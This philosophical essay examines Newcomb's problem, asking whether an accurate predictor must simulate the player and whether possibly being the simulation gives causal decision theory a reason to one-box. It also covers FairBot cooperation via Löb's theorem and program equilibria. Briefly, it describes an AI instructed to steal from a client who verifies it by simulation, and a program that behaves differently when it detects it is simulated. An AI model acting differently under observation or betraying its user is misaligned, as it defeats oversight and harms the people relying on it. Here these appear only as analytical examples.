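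It is more useful here to define a simulation more strictly, as a process that carries out your own deliberation in a copy of your situation to find out what you will choose. It starts from the state you are in when the predictor examines you, receives the inputs you will receive, and goes through steps that match yours until it reaches a choice. The fellow prisoner isn't simulating you, because he carries out his own deliberation, however much it resembles yours.

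Suppose you will decide by recalling the name of a childhood friend and taking one box if it has an even number of letters. A simulation of you retrieves the name and counts the letters. A lookup table just has "one box" written next to your name, and reading the entry involves no deliberation. But if someone filled in the entry by simulating you, a simulation still took place, just earlier. A proof derives what you will do from a description of how you decide, possibly skipping most of the steps you would go through.

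A coarse model applies a general rule to a few facts about you, without reproducing your thinking. Aaronson (2013) discusses two examples in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. One is a program he wrote that invites people to press G or H in any order and guesses the next key from patterns in their earlier presses. It was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time. He compares it with an experiment in which Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, four or more seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press. Their predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time.

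Whether the predictor simulates you matters because only a predictor that carries out your deliberation could leave you wondering whether you are the copy. The usual version of the problem doesn't specify whether the predictor does this, so you have to infer it from something else, and the obvious candidate is the predictor's accuracy.

### From accuracy to simulation

Neal argues that almost perfect accuracy requires simulation. A predictor that sorts people into groups can improve by using more attributes, perhaps eventually even details of brain anatomy down to the strengths of individual synapses. But by then each participant is unlike anyone the predictor has data on, so statistics about other people are little help. To use such details, the predictor has to know how they interact in a working brain.

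Some choices also depend on small accidents, such as an old memory surfacing while you deliberate or your pencil lead breaking in the middle of a calculation. To foresee what you do after that, the predictor has to foresee both the accident and your reaction to it. Neal concludes that an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 requires a detailed simulation of your thoughts and surroundings. He had already written in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that brain measurement and simulation was the only plausible mechanism for accurate prediction.

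The strength of this argument depends on how many people are hard to predict. Let u be the share of participants whose choices depend on such accidents, and suppose that without simulation the predictor can only toss a coin for them. Even if it is right about everybody else, its error rate is u/2. If u is one in a hundred, accuracy can't exceed 0.995. The predictor could reach 0.9999 without simulation only if u were no more than one in 5,000.

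Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He points out that you could base your choice on anything you like, such as the name of a childhood friend. He therefore calls the problem of predicting your choice "you-complete", a joke based on complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class. He thinks a predictor that reliably solves this problem must simulate you in such detail that the simulation amounts to a second copy of you. He can't see any operational difference between a perfect predictor of your actions and another instance of you, since both respond to every situation exactly as you would.

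This argument is too quick, because the predictor only has to foresee what you actually do, not everything you could do. You could base your choice on your friend's name, but you probably won't. If you are going to take one box because you read Aaronson's essay and found it convincing, a few questions about your reading might be enough to predict your choice. His argument applies to a predictor that would be right however you went about deciding. Even then, a large enough lookup table could in principle match your responses to every situation without deliberating. It is very hard to see how anyone could fill in such a table without simulating you, but that is a further argument, closer to Neal's than to Aaronson's.

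### What a good record proves

If 99 per cent of people take both boxes, a predictor can be right 99 per cent of the time by forecasting two-boxing for everybody, without looking at anyone, let alone simulating them. Neal reports that Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's Many Problems*, took the predictor's high accuracy to mean a high overall success rate of this kind, and argued that the problem then has no determinate solution. Neal replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, because that measures the predictor's skill.

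Neal is right about how to state the problem, but a participant who wants to infer the predictor's method from its record also has to separate its accuracy on one-boxers from its accuracy on two-boxers. Lewis showed that EDT recommends one-boxing when the average of these two accuracies exceeds 0.5005. A predictor that ignores who you are and forecasts one-boxing with a fixed probability q is right about one-boxers with probability q and about two-boxers with probability 1 − q. The average is therefore 0.5 for any q, even when the overall success rate is 99 per cent.

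Equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers still doesn't establish simulation. Suppose nineteen in twenty participants have a settled opinion about Newcomb's problem and report it honestly when asked. The predictor hands out a questionnaire, believes the answers, and tosses a coin for the undecided. If both the settled and the undecided participants split evenly between one-boxing and two-boxing, R is 0.975 for one-boxers and two-boxers alike.

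The predictor could be even more accurate if it chose its participants. Neal allows it to draw them from a restricted population, provided that some of them take one box, some take both, and some are inclined to think carefully. Philosophers who have published on the problem seem to qualify. They divide into one-boxers and two-boxers and rarely change sides, so a predictor that had read their work might approach an accuracy of 1 with them.

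But each of these philosophers knows what he has published. If he also knows the method, he can work out the forecast before he chooses, so his choice gives him no further evidence about it. The questionnaire has the same defect. Accurate methods that take little effort tend to rely on facts that the participant also knows, and in that case he isn't facing a genuine Newcomb problem. This helps the argument for simulation, which has to explain how a predictor could be nearly always right about people who can't tell what it will forecast. Access to their publications wouldn't explain that.

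The record also has to be long enough. In Aaronson's version, the predictor has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.99 would get 300 predictions in a row right about one time in twenty, so a record of that length is only weak evidence that the accuracy is any higher. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.9999 would have the same chance of getting about 30,000 in a row right. Many of the predictions would also have to be about people who dithered, changed their minds or decided on a whim, because a questionnaire gets those people wrong. Leslie's imagined twenty thousand trials, in which he often chose as randomly as he could, would be much better evidence of simulation than twenty thousand correct predictions about people with firm opinions.

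### Predicting a program by proof

If the player is a computer program, a predictor may be able to predict its choice correctly every time without running it. Imagine a program that spends a million steps weighing the arguments and then takes one box whatever the result. A predictor that reads the code can prove from the last instruction that the program will one-box, without going through the million steps that a simulation would require.

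In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a less obvious case, in which two programs that can read each other's source code play the prisoner's dilemma once. Barasz and colleagues describe this situation as analogous to Newcomb's problem and say that alternatives to CDT and EDT proposed for that problem inspired their work.

A natural strategy for such a program is to simulate its opponent and see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes. Earlier writers avoided this regress with a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. This program can't be exploited, but it defects against a program that does the same thing in slightly different code.

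Barasz and colleagues instead consider FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. The proof has to follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which statements about programs can be encoded.

When FairBot plays against another FairBot, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with this, and at first sight so would mutual defection. Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □φ be the statement that φ has a proof. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is that

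if the axioms prove □φ → φ, then they prove φ.

FairBot cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, let φ be the statement that both cooperate. Their code makes it easy to prove □φ → φ, which means that if φ is provable, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, φ is then provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate without running each other. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof.

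The FairBot in this proof can search forever, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) covers versions that stop after a fixed amount of searching. Two such FairBots defect if the limit is too low for either to complete a proof, and cooperate if it is high enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

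You could build a Newcomb predictor on the same principle, one that fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the player will one-box. As long as its axioms are sound, it never fills the box for a two-boxer. But it also leaves the box empty for a one-boxer whose choice it can't prove, so it may be less accurate for one-boxers. Barasz and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct agents whose behaviour none of their formal systems can settle. Those agents are logical formulas, though, and the practical versions of Barasz and colleagues' own agents always give an answer.

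A predictor that is always right about programs could therefore be proving what they will do instead of simulating them. How much this weakens the argument for simulation depends on the program. If there is no shortcut to working out what the program will do, the shortest proof may have to write out every step of the run, and producing that proof would carry out the deliberation about as fully as a simulation would. When the participant is human, proof isn't yet a serious alternative to simulation, because nobody has a person's source code or knows of a shortcut through a person's deliberation.

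### What a simulation needs

To simulate you, the predictor needs your state at the moment of examination. In Neal's description, it uses advanced technology to measure your brain and body in great detail without changing how you think. It must also know what is in the deliberation room, because the simulated copy of you has to be in a copy of that room. If your pencil breaks, for example, the copy's pencil has to break at the same moment. The real room has to be isolated from the outside world, because if your sister could call you while you were deciding, the predictor would have to simulate her as well.

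The simulation also has to finish before you start to deliberate, so it must run faster than your own thinking. Neal mentions that the predictor could instead put you in a strong gravitational field on your way to the deliberation room, which would slow down time for you. Current physics allows this, though he calls it utterly impractical.

*A Turing test for free will* (2013) cites a result that simulating a decision process is strictly harder than making the decision. Aaronson doesn't think this protects anyone from prediction, because the predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the person it predicts. For example, a single program can simulate any program that takes n² steps on an input of size n, using only about n to the power 2.0001 steps. The result does make it hard for people to predict themselves.

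The copy must also be unable to tell that it is a copy, or at least unable to act on it. A program that could tell the difference could take one box in the simulation and both boxes when the money was real. The predictor would then wrongly predict one-boxing and fill the box. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) explicitly assume this condition in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, which studies games where one player can pay to simulate another.

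In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each, but the company may have instructed it to take everything. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and find out. The game has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the company has it steal 7 per cent of the time. At that rate, simulation is worth exactly what it costs her, because it spares her a 7 per cent chance of losing $100,000. Over a wide range of prices, making simulation cheaper leads the company to steal less often but doesn't lead Alice to simulate more.

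You can't conclude that a predictor has simulated you just because it can. The numbers don't apply to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has different aims, but the cost of computing matters there too. If a predictor has to pay for its computing and is content to be right nine times in ten, it would probably do better to use the questionnaire.

### A player who predicts the predictor

A simulation can also fail because the player simulates the predictor. Suppose the player is a program that has the predictor's code as well as its own. It runs the predictor on itself, reads the forecast and does the opposite, taking both boxes if the forecast is one-boxing and one box if it is two-boxing.

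Suppose the player is a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of the forecast. Any forecast about this program is wrong. If the predictor works by simulation, it never produces a forecast, because the simulated player runs the predictor, which starts another simulation of the player, and so on without end. If the predictor instead gives up after an hour and guesses, the player still does the opposite, as long as it can wait that long and reproduce the guess. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) describes an agent of this kind, who reacts to a prediction about herself by falsifying it, and concludes that no general algorithm can predict what agents will do. It compares this with Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

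Philosophers have discussed a physical version, now known as "the paradox of predictability", since the 1960s. In a deterministic universe, someone who knew the laws and the complete initial state should be able to predict everything. Yet you can build a simple device that turns green if you show it the prediction "red" and red if you show it "green". In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael asks what would happen if Laplace's imaginary intelligence, which knows the position and momentum of every particle, had to reveal its prediction to such a device.

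Rummens and Cuypers (2010) answer the paradox of predictability by distinguishing external from embedded predictors. An external predictor stands outside the universe and doesn't affect it. An embedded predictor's forecast is a physical event that can help cause what happens next, so there may be no forecast that the predictor can reveal and still get right. Others disagree about how much the paradox shows. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* argues that it comes from confusing mental with physical notions and has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks that the existing solutions underestimate it.

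This dispute doesn't affect a Newcomb predictor as long as it hides its forecast until you have chosen. The predictor is still embedded, because it is part of the physical world. Aaronson observes that a predictor can prove afterwards that it knew your choice by putting its prediction in a sealed envelope. The opaque box serves the same purpose, but it must not reveal its contents early. If it rattles when it is full, for example, a player who wants to defy the predictor can do so.

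The predictor must keep its forecast secret and also prevent the player from working it out. In Neal's version the player has pencil, paper and ample time, whereas the predictor had to finish before the player sat down. Given the predictor's program and its measurements of the player's brain, the player could in principle repeat its calculation. No human could do this in practice, but a program with a fast computer might. The predictor therefore has to withhold something the player would need, such as its code, its measurements or the random numbers it used, or have far more computing power than the player. Neal's conditions already exclude a player who can repeat the calculation, because they require that nothing the player knows changes the chance that the prediction is right.

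Someone who only wants money has no reason to defy the predictor. If he finds out the forecast, he takes both boxes whatever it is, so a forecast of two-boxing would be correct. This removes the contradiction but not the regress, because a predictor that simulates him still has to simulate him running the predictor. A predictor might avoid the regress by proving that he takes both boxes whatever forecast he finds.

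### Copying a person and copying a program

In a world governed by classical physics, you could in principle simulate a person perfectly. You could measure the position and velocity of every molecule as precisely as you liked without disturbing any of them, then calculate what they would do.

Quantum physics rules this out because, according to the no-cloning theorem, no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine could copy two distinct states, A and B. A system can also be in a combination of A and B, and because the laws of quantum theory are linear, the machine must treat the combination as the sum of its parts. The output is then a combination of "two As" and "two Bs", in which the two systems are linked. A successful copy would instead give two separate systems, each in the original combination, so the machine has failed to copy it.

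The theorem doesn't settle whether someone could simulate you well enough to predict one choice between two options. That depends on whether thinking involves only fairly coarse features of the brain, which the predictor could measure without doing damage. Aaronson thinks the brain is not a quantum computer in any interesting sense, because delicate quantum states could hardly survive in anything so warm and wet. But he takes seriously the possibility that the brain amplifies microscopic quantum events until they affect what a person does. If an error in the predictor's measurements doubled every second, it would be about a billion times larger after half a minute.

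Neal says he is only somewhat informed on this, but he suspects that someone could in principle simulate a conscious being quite similar to you. For some participants, though, he expects that the simulated person would quite often choose differently from the real one, because the decision depends on details of memory or on the exact timing of a reaction. If he is right, his argument from accuracy has a problem. Only simulation could make a predictor almost perfect with everybody, but even simulation may not be accurate enough for human beings. Neal thinks the practical difficulties are almost certainly insurmountable, but he assumes a close simulation so that he can ask what you should do.

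If all you know is that R is 0.7, or even 0.9, you have little reason to think that anyone has simulated you. Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation so good that you couldn't tell whether you were in it, but which was right only 70 per cent of the time. He allows one exception, in which the simulation is good but the predictor's assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly.

A program on an ordinary digital computer, however, can be copied exactly. Its state is a finite list of ones and zeros, and engineers design computers to copy such lists exactly, whatever quantum events go on in the chips. The same code in the same state with the same inputs gives the same output. Neal describes a predictor that runs a duplicate of the program on a faster computer, in the same artificial room, and so has a perfect forecast before the original "enters". The room has to be artificial too. If the program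 receives live video from the outside world, or draws random numbers from a physical source, the predictor also has to foresee those inputs.

Neal sets this case aside because the standard problem is about how human beings should decide. But a program in that position could have a better reason to expect simulation than any human participant has. If it knew that the predictor had its code, current state and inputs, and could run them with little compute, simulation would be the obvious method to expect, even if there were no past predictions to infer it from.

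## If you might be the simulation: a causal argument for one-boxing

If the predictor simulates you in enough detail, the simulation contains someone with your memories and your opinions about decision theory who is facing the same two boxes. You may be that person. If so, the predictor hasn't filled the real opaque box yet, and what it puts there will depend on what you choose now.

This gives a follower of CDT a reason to take one box in a single play. The argument has four premises.

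1. To make its forecast, the predictor runs a simulation of you, and the simulation has experience like yours.
2. You can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation.
3. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the real opaque box or to leave it empty.
4. Whichever of the two you are, you care how much money the real participant receives.

One-boxing may therefore cause the real participant to get a million dollars, and at worst it costs him $1,000. The argument doesn't need causes that work backwards in time. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* points out in its discussion that the simulated choice comes before the prediction and influences it in the ordinary forward direction. You may be the simulation, in which case the prediction hasn't been made yet.

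Neal finds it strange that Lewis described prediction by replica in 1979 without drawing this conclusion. Neal had the idea in the 1980s and wrote a paper on it, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The first version to attract much notice was Aaronson's November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. He says he used to think the set-up contradictory, but had now found a way to take one box and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a reliable predictor contains a copy of you by definition. Pinching yourself wouldn't prove that you are the real one, because the copy would pinch itself too and be just as convinced.

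The argument relies too heavily on this definition. A questionnaire might predict your choice very well, but that gives you no reason to think you might be a questionnaire. Neal's version, published a year later in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, relies instead on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious.

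Neal also uses the argument against a well-known thought experiment of Nozick's, in which a friend of yours can see into the opaque box. Nozick argues that whatever the friend sees, he would want you to take both boxes, so you should take both. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, your friend may not be there, and if the predictor has simulated him too, he should advise you to take one box. That seems right as long as the friend shares your uncertainty. A friend who knew he was looking at the real box would still want you to take both, but you can't know that you have such a friend.

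### What one-boxing is worth

Neal's 2026 paper works out the payoffs. They all go to the real participant, whichever of the two you are.

| | You are real, box full | You are real, box empty | You are simulated, real person one-boxes | You are simulated, real person two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You one-box | M | 0 | M | M + K |
| You two-box | M + K | K | 0 | K |
| Gain from one-boxing | −K | −K | M | M |

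Two-boxing is better in both columns where you are real, and one-boxing is better in both columns where you are simulated. Neither act dominates, so a follower of CDT now has to use probabilities. The relevant one is a self-locating credence, that is, how probable you think it is that you are one particular individual among several who share your experience. Let q be your credence that you are the simulation. The expected causal gain from one-boxing is

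qM − (1 − q)K

With one simulation and nothing to tell the two of you apart, it is natural to set q at 1/2. The gain is then $500,000 − $500, or $499,500. More generally, CDT favours one-boxing when

q > K/(M + K) = 1/1,001

The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in this calculation, but it does matter for EDT. Suppose that whichever of the two you are, the other one makes the same choice as you with probability R. With q at 1/2, the values are

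V(one-box) = RM + (1 − R)(M + K)/2

V(two-box) = RK + (1 − R)(M + K)/2

The difference is R(M − K), or $999,000 times R. At an accuracy of 0.9999, it is about $998,900, twice the figure for CDT.

The two theories agree about what to do, but the advantage of doing it is twice as large under EDT as under CDT. Neal explains that CDT counts only what one of you brings about. If both of you switch from two boxes to one, the real participant gets M instead of K, a gain of $999,000, and each of you expects to contribute $499,500 of that. EDT counts the whole gain, because your choice is also evidence that the other one chooses the same way. If R were only 0.5, your choice would be no evidence about the other's, and the advantage under EDT would also be $499,500.

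### How much suspicion is enough

Neal assumes you know that the predictor works by simulation. But the threshold of 1 in 1,001 is so low that merely suspecting it might be enough. Let s be the probability that the predictor simulates people, and suppose that, if it does, you would divide your credence evenly between being the simulation and being the real person. Then q is s/2, and CDT favours one-boxing once s is above about 1 in 500.

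This helps with an objection that one of Aaronson's readers raised under the original post. If the simulation argument became famous and everybody accepted it, the predictor could stop simulating people and just check whether they had heard of the argument. But then you would know that nobody was simulating you, and you should take both boxes. Under a later post, Aaronson replied that a lazy predictor would tempt people back to two-boxing, which would force it to become careful again, until the share of two-boxers reached an equilibrium. The low threshold suggests a simpler outcome, because taking both boxes would be worthwhile only if people thought the chance of a simulation was below 1 in 500. If the predictor keeps its method secret, they may keep taking one box, and it can keep skipping the simulations.

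Decisions that rest on such small probabilities are fragile, though, because other unlikely possibilities matter too. You might be in a simulation run by somebody who plans to reward the real person for taking both boxes. CDT favours one-boxing only if the probability of being simulated by a predictor that rewards one-boxers exceeds the probability of this alternative by at least about one in a thousand. Neal also mentions, but sets aside, the worry that there may be no real participant and no real money. These possibilities matter little if you have good evidence that the predictor simulates people and follows the stated rules, but they matter a lot if you have only a 1 in 400 suspicion that it does.

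### Does the simulation experience anything?

You may think that a computer running a model of your brain has no experience, however well it predicts you. The simulation would then be what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. You know that you have experience, so you would conclude that you are not the simulation. Neal accepts that this would defeat the argument, and thinks you should then treat the predictor like one that relies on statistics and take both boxes.

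You would have to be very sure of this objection to act on it. Suppose you think there is a one in ten chance that functionalism is right about simulated minds, and that if it is, you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Your credence in being the simulation is then 1/20, fifty times the threshold. The simulation argument therefore supports one-boxing for everyone except those who are almost certain that simulations have no experience.

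A more practical objection is that the simulation might have experiences, but much cruder ones than a real person has. The predictor might model your reasoning about the boxes in detail but leave out the ache in your knee and the grain of the table. If you know that it leaves such things out, and you notice the grain, you can conclude that you are real.

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, says that the simulation would no longer serve its purpose if you knew whether you were in it. This is right if your choice depends on that knowledge, because the predictor would then predict your choice incorrectly. But it doesn't hold in general, because the predictor could give the simulated person a false belief that he sees the grain. If you take both boxes because you have noticed the grain, he does too, and the prediction is correct even though his experience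 is less detailed than yours.

The predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the simulation has experience like yours. The predictor needs the simulated person to make the same judgements as you, and functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether someone who makes all your judgements also has your experience. A functionalist will say that you can't rely on noticing the grain, because the simulated person is just as sure that he has noticed it.

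### Would the simulated person care?

If you are the simulation, the predictor will probably end your existence soon after you choose, and you will never spend any of the money. If you are also selfish, you may not care how much the real participant wins.

Neal argues that if you don't care what happens in the cases where you are simulated, you should decide as if you were real, because your choice affects what you want only if you are. CDT then recommends two boxes and EDT recommends one, as in the original problem. So a causal argument for one-boxing requires some concern for the real person.

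In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asks Aaronson what the simulated person will find in the box. Aaronson answers that it doesn't matter. The simulated person may find a million, or nothing, or vanish as soon as he has chosen. Aaronson holds that learning you might be the simulation should change your behaviour but not your goal, which he assumes is still to make the real you richer.

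Aaronson admits that this seems to conflict with a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil, at his base on the moon, learns that his enemies have made a perfect replica of him and will punish it unless it surrenders. He can't tell whether he is the replica, and this is supposed to persuade him to surrender. The threat works only if the replica cares about its own fate and not just about the original's success. Aaronson suggests that the two cases may differ in what we know about the duplicate's interests. In Newcomb's problem, we aren't told what the simulated person stands to gain or lose, so we can consider only the real person's interests.

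The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the simulated person doesn't have to care more about the real person than about himself. Suppose he values a dollar for the real person at some fraction of a dollar for himself. If q is 1/2, one-boxing is better when that fraction is more than K/M, or one in a thousand. He can care about himself five hundred times as much as about the real person and still take one box. Dr. Evil could also surrender while having these preferences.

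Neal goes further and doubts that complete indifference is coherent. The simulated person's thoughts are almost identical to the real one's, and he is never sure that he isn't the real one. Neal says that if he cares only about "me" and not about people who resemble him, he has no reason to care about his own future self either, since who he is changes from minute to minute. This argument is less convincing, because most people think their later selves are connected to them in a way that a duplicate in another room is not, and they could be selfish in that sense without contradiction.

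Neal gives a better reply in his 2006 paper, where he supposes that you had always meant to give the money to a good cause. A charity benefits just as much from the million whether you are the real person or the simulation, so your desires no longer refer to yourself. Anyone who finds the selfish simulation a serious obstacle can replace the original problem with this one. The usual argument for two-boxing applies equally well to this version, since a charity would also rather have M + K than M.

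### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

In the standard problem, you know that the predictor has already filled the boxes, which you wouldn't know if you might be the simulation. A two-boxer can therefore accept every premise and reply that the argument is about a different problem. CDT still recommends taking both boxes to anyone who is sure that the boxes are already full or empty.

Neal concedes that you could read the problem this way. But he believes that only simulation could make a predictor almost perfect, so on this reading there can't be a Newcomb problem with an almost perfect predictor. If you allow simulation, such a problem is possible, but CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. He argues that either way, one-boxers can't use the almost perfect predictor as evidence for EDT and against CDT. Many people find one-boxing obvious when R is 0.9999, and Neal thinks they may be right,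 for a reason consistent with CDT.

The simulation argument depends on the claim that a predictor must simulate the player to be almost perfectly accurate. That claim fails if the player is a program and the predictor can prove what it will do. Many people who one-box when the predictor's accuracy is 0.9999 would also one-box at 0.9, where they have little reason to expect a simulation, so their intuition probably comes from something else.

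The argument is also in some tension with another of Neal's conditions, that participants don't act to benefit one another. The simulated person's concern for the real one breaks this condition if they count as different participants. If they count as the same person, he is only trying to get the money for himself. The argument fits the original problem best on this second view, which is close to Aaronson's definition of "you".

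One of Aaronson's readers suggested that a predictor who has never been wrong might be a stage magician who changes the contents of the box after you choose. This explanation is simpler than a machine that simulates people, and it also gives you a causal reason to take one box. But it contradicts the story, in which the contents are fixed before the real participant chooses. The simulation argument keeps that condition and drops only the assumption that you know you are the real participant.

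### If you can see the million

When both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT normally agree on taking both. Seeing the money may also tell you whether you are the simulation, depending on what the predictor puts in the simulated box. It has to put something there, and it can't copy the contents of the real box because it hasn't decided on them yet.

Suppose the predictor always shows the simulated person a full box. If you see an empty one, you know you are real, and you may as well take both boxes. If you see a million, you could be either real or simulated.

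- You are the sort of person who takes one box on seeing a million. Then the simulated person did so, the real box is full, and both of you see a million. Your credence that you are the simulation is 1/2, and one-boxing is ahead by $499,500.
- You are the sort of person who takes both. Then the simulated person did so, and the real box is empty. Only the simulation ever sees a million, so the sight of it tells you that you are the simulation. Taking one box instead would gain the real participant the whole million.

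In both cases, CDT recommends taking one box when both are full. If you follow this advice, you get the million, and the prediction is correct.

Suppose the predictor always shows the simulated person an empty box. If you see a million, you know you are real and the prediction is over, so you take both boxes. If you see an empty box, you may be the simulation, so you take only that box to get the real one filled. The real participant then gets M + K, and the predictor is wrong. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* calls a player who chooses this way a "rebel". The rebel wins because the predictor tested him in a situation that the real participant never meets. Treutlein's remark applies here, since a real participant who finds the million can tell that he isn't in the simulation.

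A more careful predictor could run two simulations, one with a full box and one with an empty box, and fill the real box if both simulated people take only one box. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* gives a probability of 2/3 that you are in a simulation, because two of the three people in your position are. But this probability should change once you see what the box contains. If all three would take one box whatever they saw, one simulated person and the real participant would see a full box, so seeing a full box lowers the probability to 1/2. Only the other simulated person would see an empty box, so seeing an empty box would make it certain that you are simulated.

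With two simulations, CDT no longer guarantees one-boxing. Suppose the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the two simulated people choose differently, and you expect all the others to take both boxes. One-boxing then gains nothing if you are simulated, because the other simulated person's choice keeps the opaque box empty, and it costs you $1,000 if you are real. Always taking one box and always taking both are therefore both stable under CDT, although the first earns the real participant $999,000 more.

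### Identifying with a prediction that nobody simulated

This argument depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor runs a program to see what it will do, CDT recommends that the program take one box. If the predictor instead proves from the code what the program will do, CDT recommends taking both. The program can't detect the difference, and the forecast is equally good, so you might think its choice shouldn't depend on the predictor's method.

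Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should think you might be an entity in the predictor's mind even if it doesn't literally simulate you. Their reason is that whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. If you believe the prediction will match your act exactly, you should perhaps treat the prediction as an exact copy of yourself. CDT then recommends one-boxing by the usual calculation, and you don't have to settle whether simulations have experience.

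The obvious objection is that a prediction may be a single word on a piece of paper. Being uncertain who you are normally means that several individuals share your evidence and you don't know which of them you are, but a piece of paper has no evidence. You can know that you aren't a piece of paper in the same way that you can know you aren't a zombie. Here even a functionalist would agree, because the word on the paper shares only your final answer and doesn't do what your mind does.

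Matching answers also seems too broad a test of what you might be. Suppose that the disease genes in Nozick's example of Joe completely determined his choice of career. Their "answer" would then always match Joe's, so by the same reasoning he should give some credence to being the genes, and choose athletics in order to be healthy. Causal decision theorists would regard that as a mistake. A defender of the test could reply that genes don't predict anything. But a predictor that reads your DNA at birth does make a prediction, based on nothing else about you. If you think you might be that prediction but not the genes it came from, you must be using some test besides matching answers.

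Cooper and colleagues also compare their approach with theories, including FDT, on which your decision settles both the prediction and the act. On the simulation view, you may be able to influence either the prediction or which boxes the real person takes, but never both. CDT therefore values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing here, while someone who thought their decision settled both would put the difference at $999,000.

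They mainly aim to find beliefs about who you might be under which CDT would permit the *ex ante* optimal policy in a wide range of problems. They show that such beliefs often exist, even when the beliefs can't depend on the payoffs. This restriction rules out the crudest ways of choosing beliefs to get the answer you want. But the fact that a belief would lead you to the best policy is no evidence that it is true. If the predictor really runs a simulation, you have an independent reason to think you might be in it. If it doesn't, the main reason for the belief seems to be that it makes CDT recommend one-boxing.

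Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to this approach. When a small change in your policy can abruptly change the prediction, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes CDT compatible with the best policy in every such problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever your probability of one-boxing is at least one half. The best policy is to one-box with a probability of exactly one half, which earns $1,000,500 on average. If you follow CDT, you will accept a mixture only if both acts look equally good to you, so your credence that you are the simulation would have to balance the million against the thousand exactly. If the thousand were two thousand, the best policy would be the same, but you would need a different credence.

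## How nested simulation turns one game into a repeated game

If a predictor and a player simulate each other, the chain of simulations never ends. A small chance at each step that no further simulation starts is enough to end the chain, which then works much like a history of past rounds. The innermost game comes first, each game around it can respond to what happened further in, and the real game comes last. Two players who meet only once can then have the same reasons to cooperate as players who meet repeatedly.

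Most of the results are about players with their own interests, usually in the prisoner's dilemma. A Newcomb predictor isn't such a player, so only some of the results apply to it.

### A program that copies what it simulates

Suppose your payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are these, and the other player's are the mirror image.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
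| You defect | 5 | 2 |

Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then chooses a move. You might submit one that runs the other program and copies its move, but two of these would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by adding one line, which makes the program cooperate with a small probability e without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as that program's opponent, and copies the resulting move.

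If you both submit this program, yours will probably run the other player's, which will probably run yours again, and so on. The chain stops with probability e at each step, so it ends sooner or later. The last program to be run cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the real game. The two programs therefore always cooperate, however small e is.

You could try to exploit the other player by submitting a program that always defects. His program cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies your defection, so you earn

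5e + 2(1 − e) = 2 + 3e

By cooperating you would have earned 3. Always defecting is therefore no better than cooperating as long as e is at most 1/3.

A subtler program might defect only some of the time, say with probability d. In this game, defecting gains you 2 whatever the other player does, and his defecting costs you 3 whatever you do. His program defects with probability (1 − e)d, because it copies a fresh run of yours. Your expected gain over steady cooperation is

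2d − 3(1 − e)d = (3e − 1)d

which is again no more than zero when e is at most 1/3. Your program can't behave well in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both. Submitting Oesterheld's program is therefore a best reply to itself, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

The limit on e depends on the payoffs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 2 and 0. Defecting then gains only 1, and e can be as high as 2/3.

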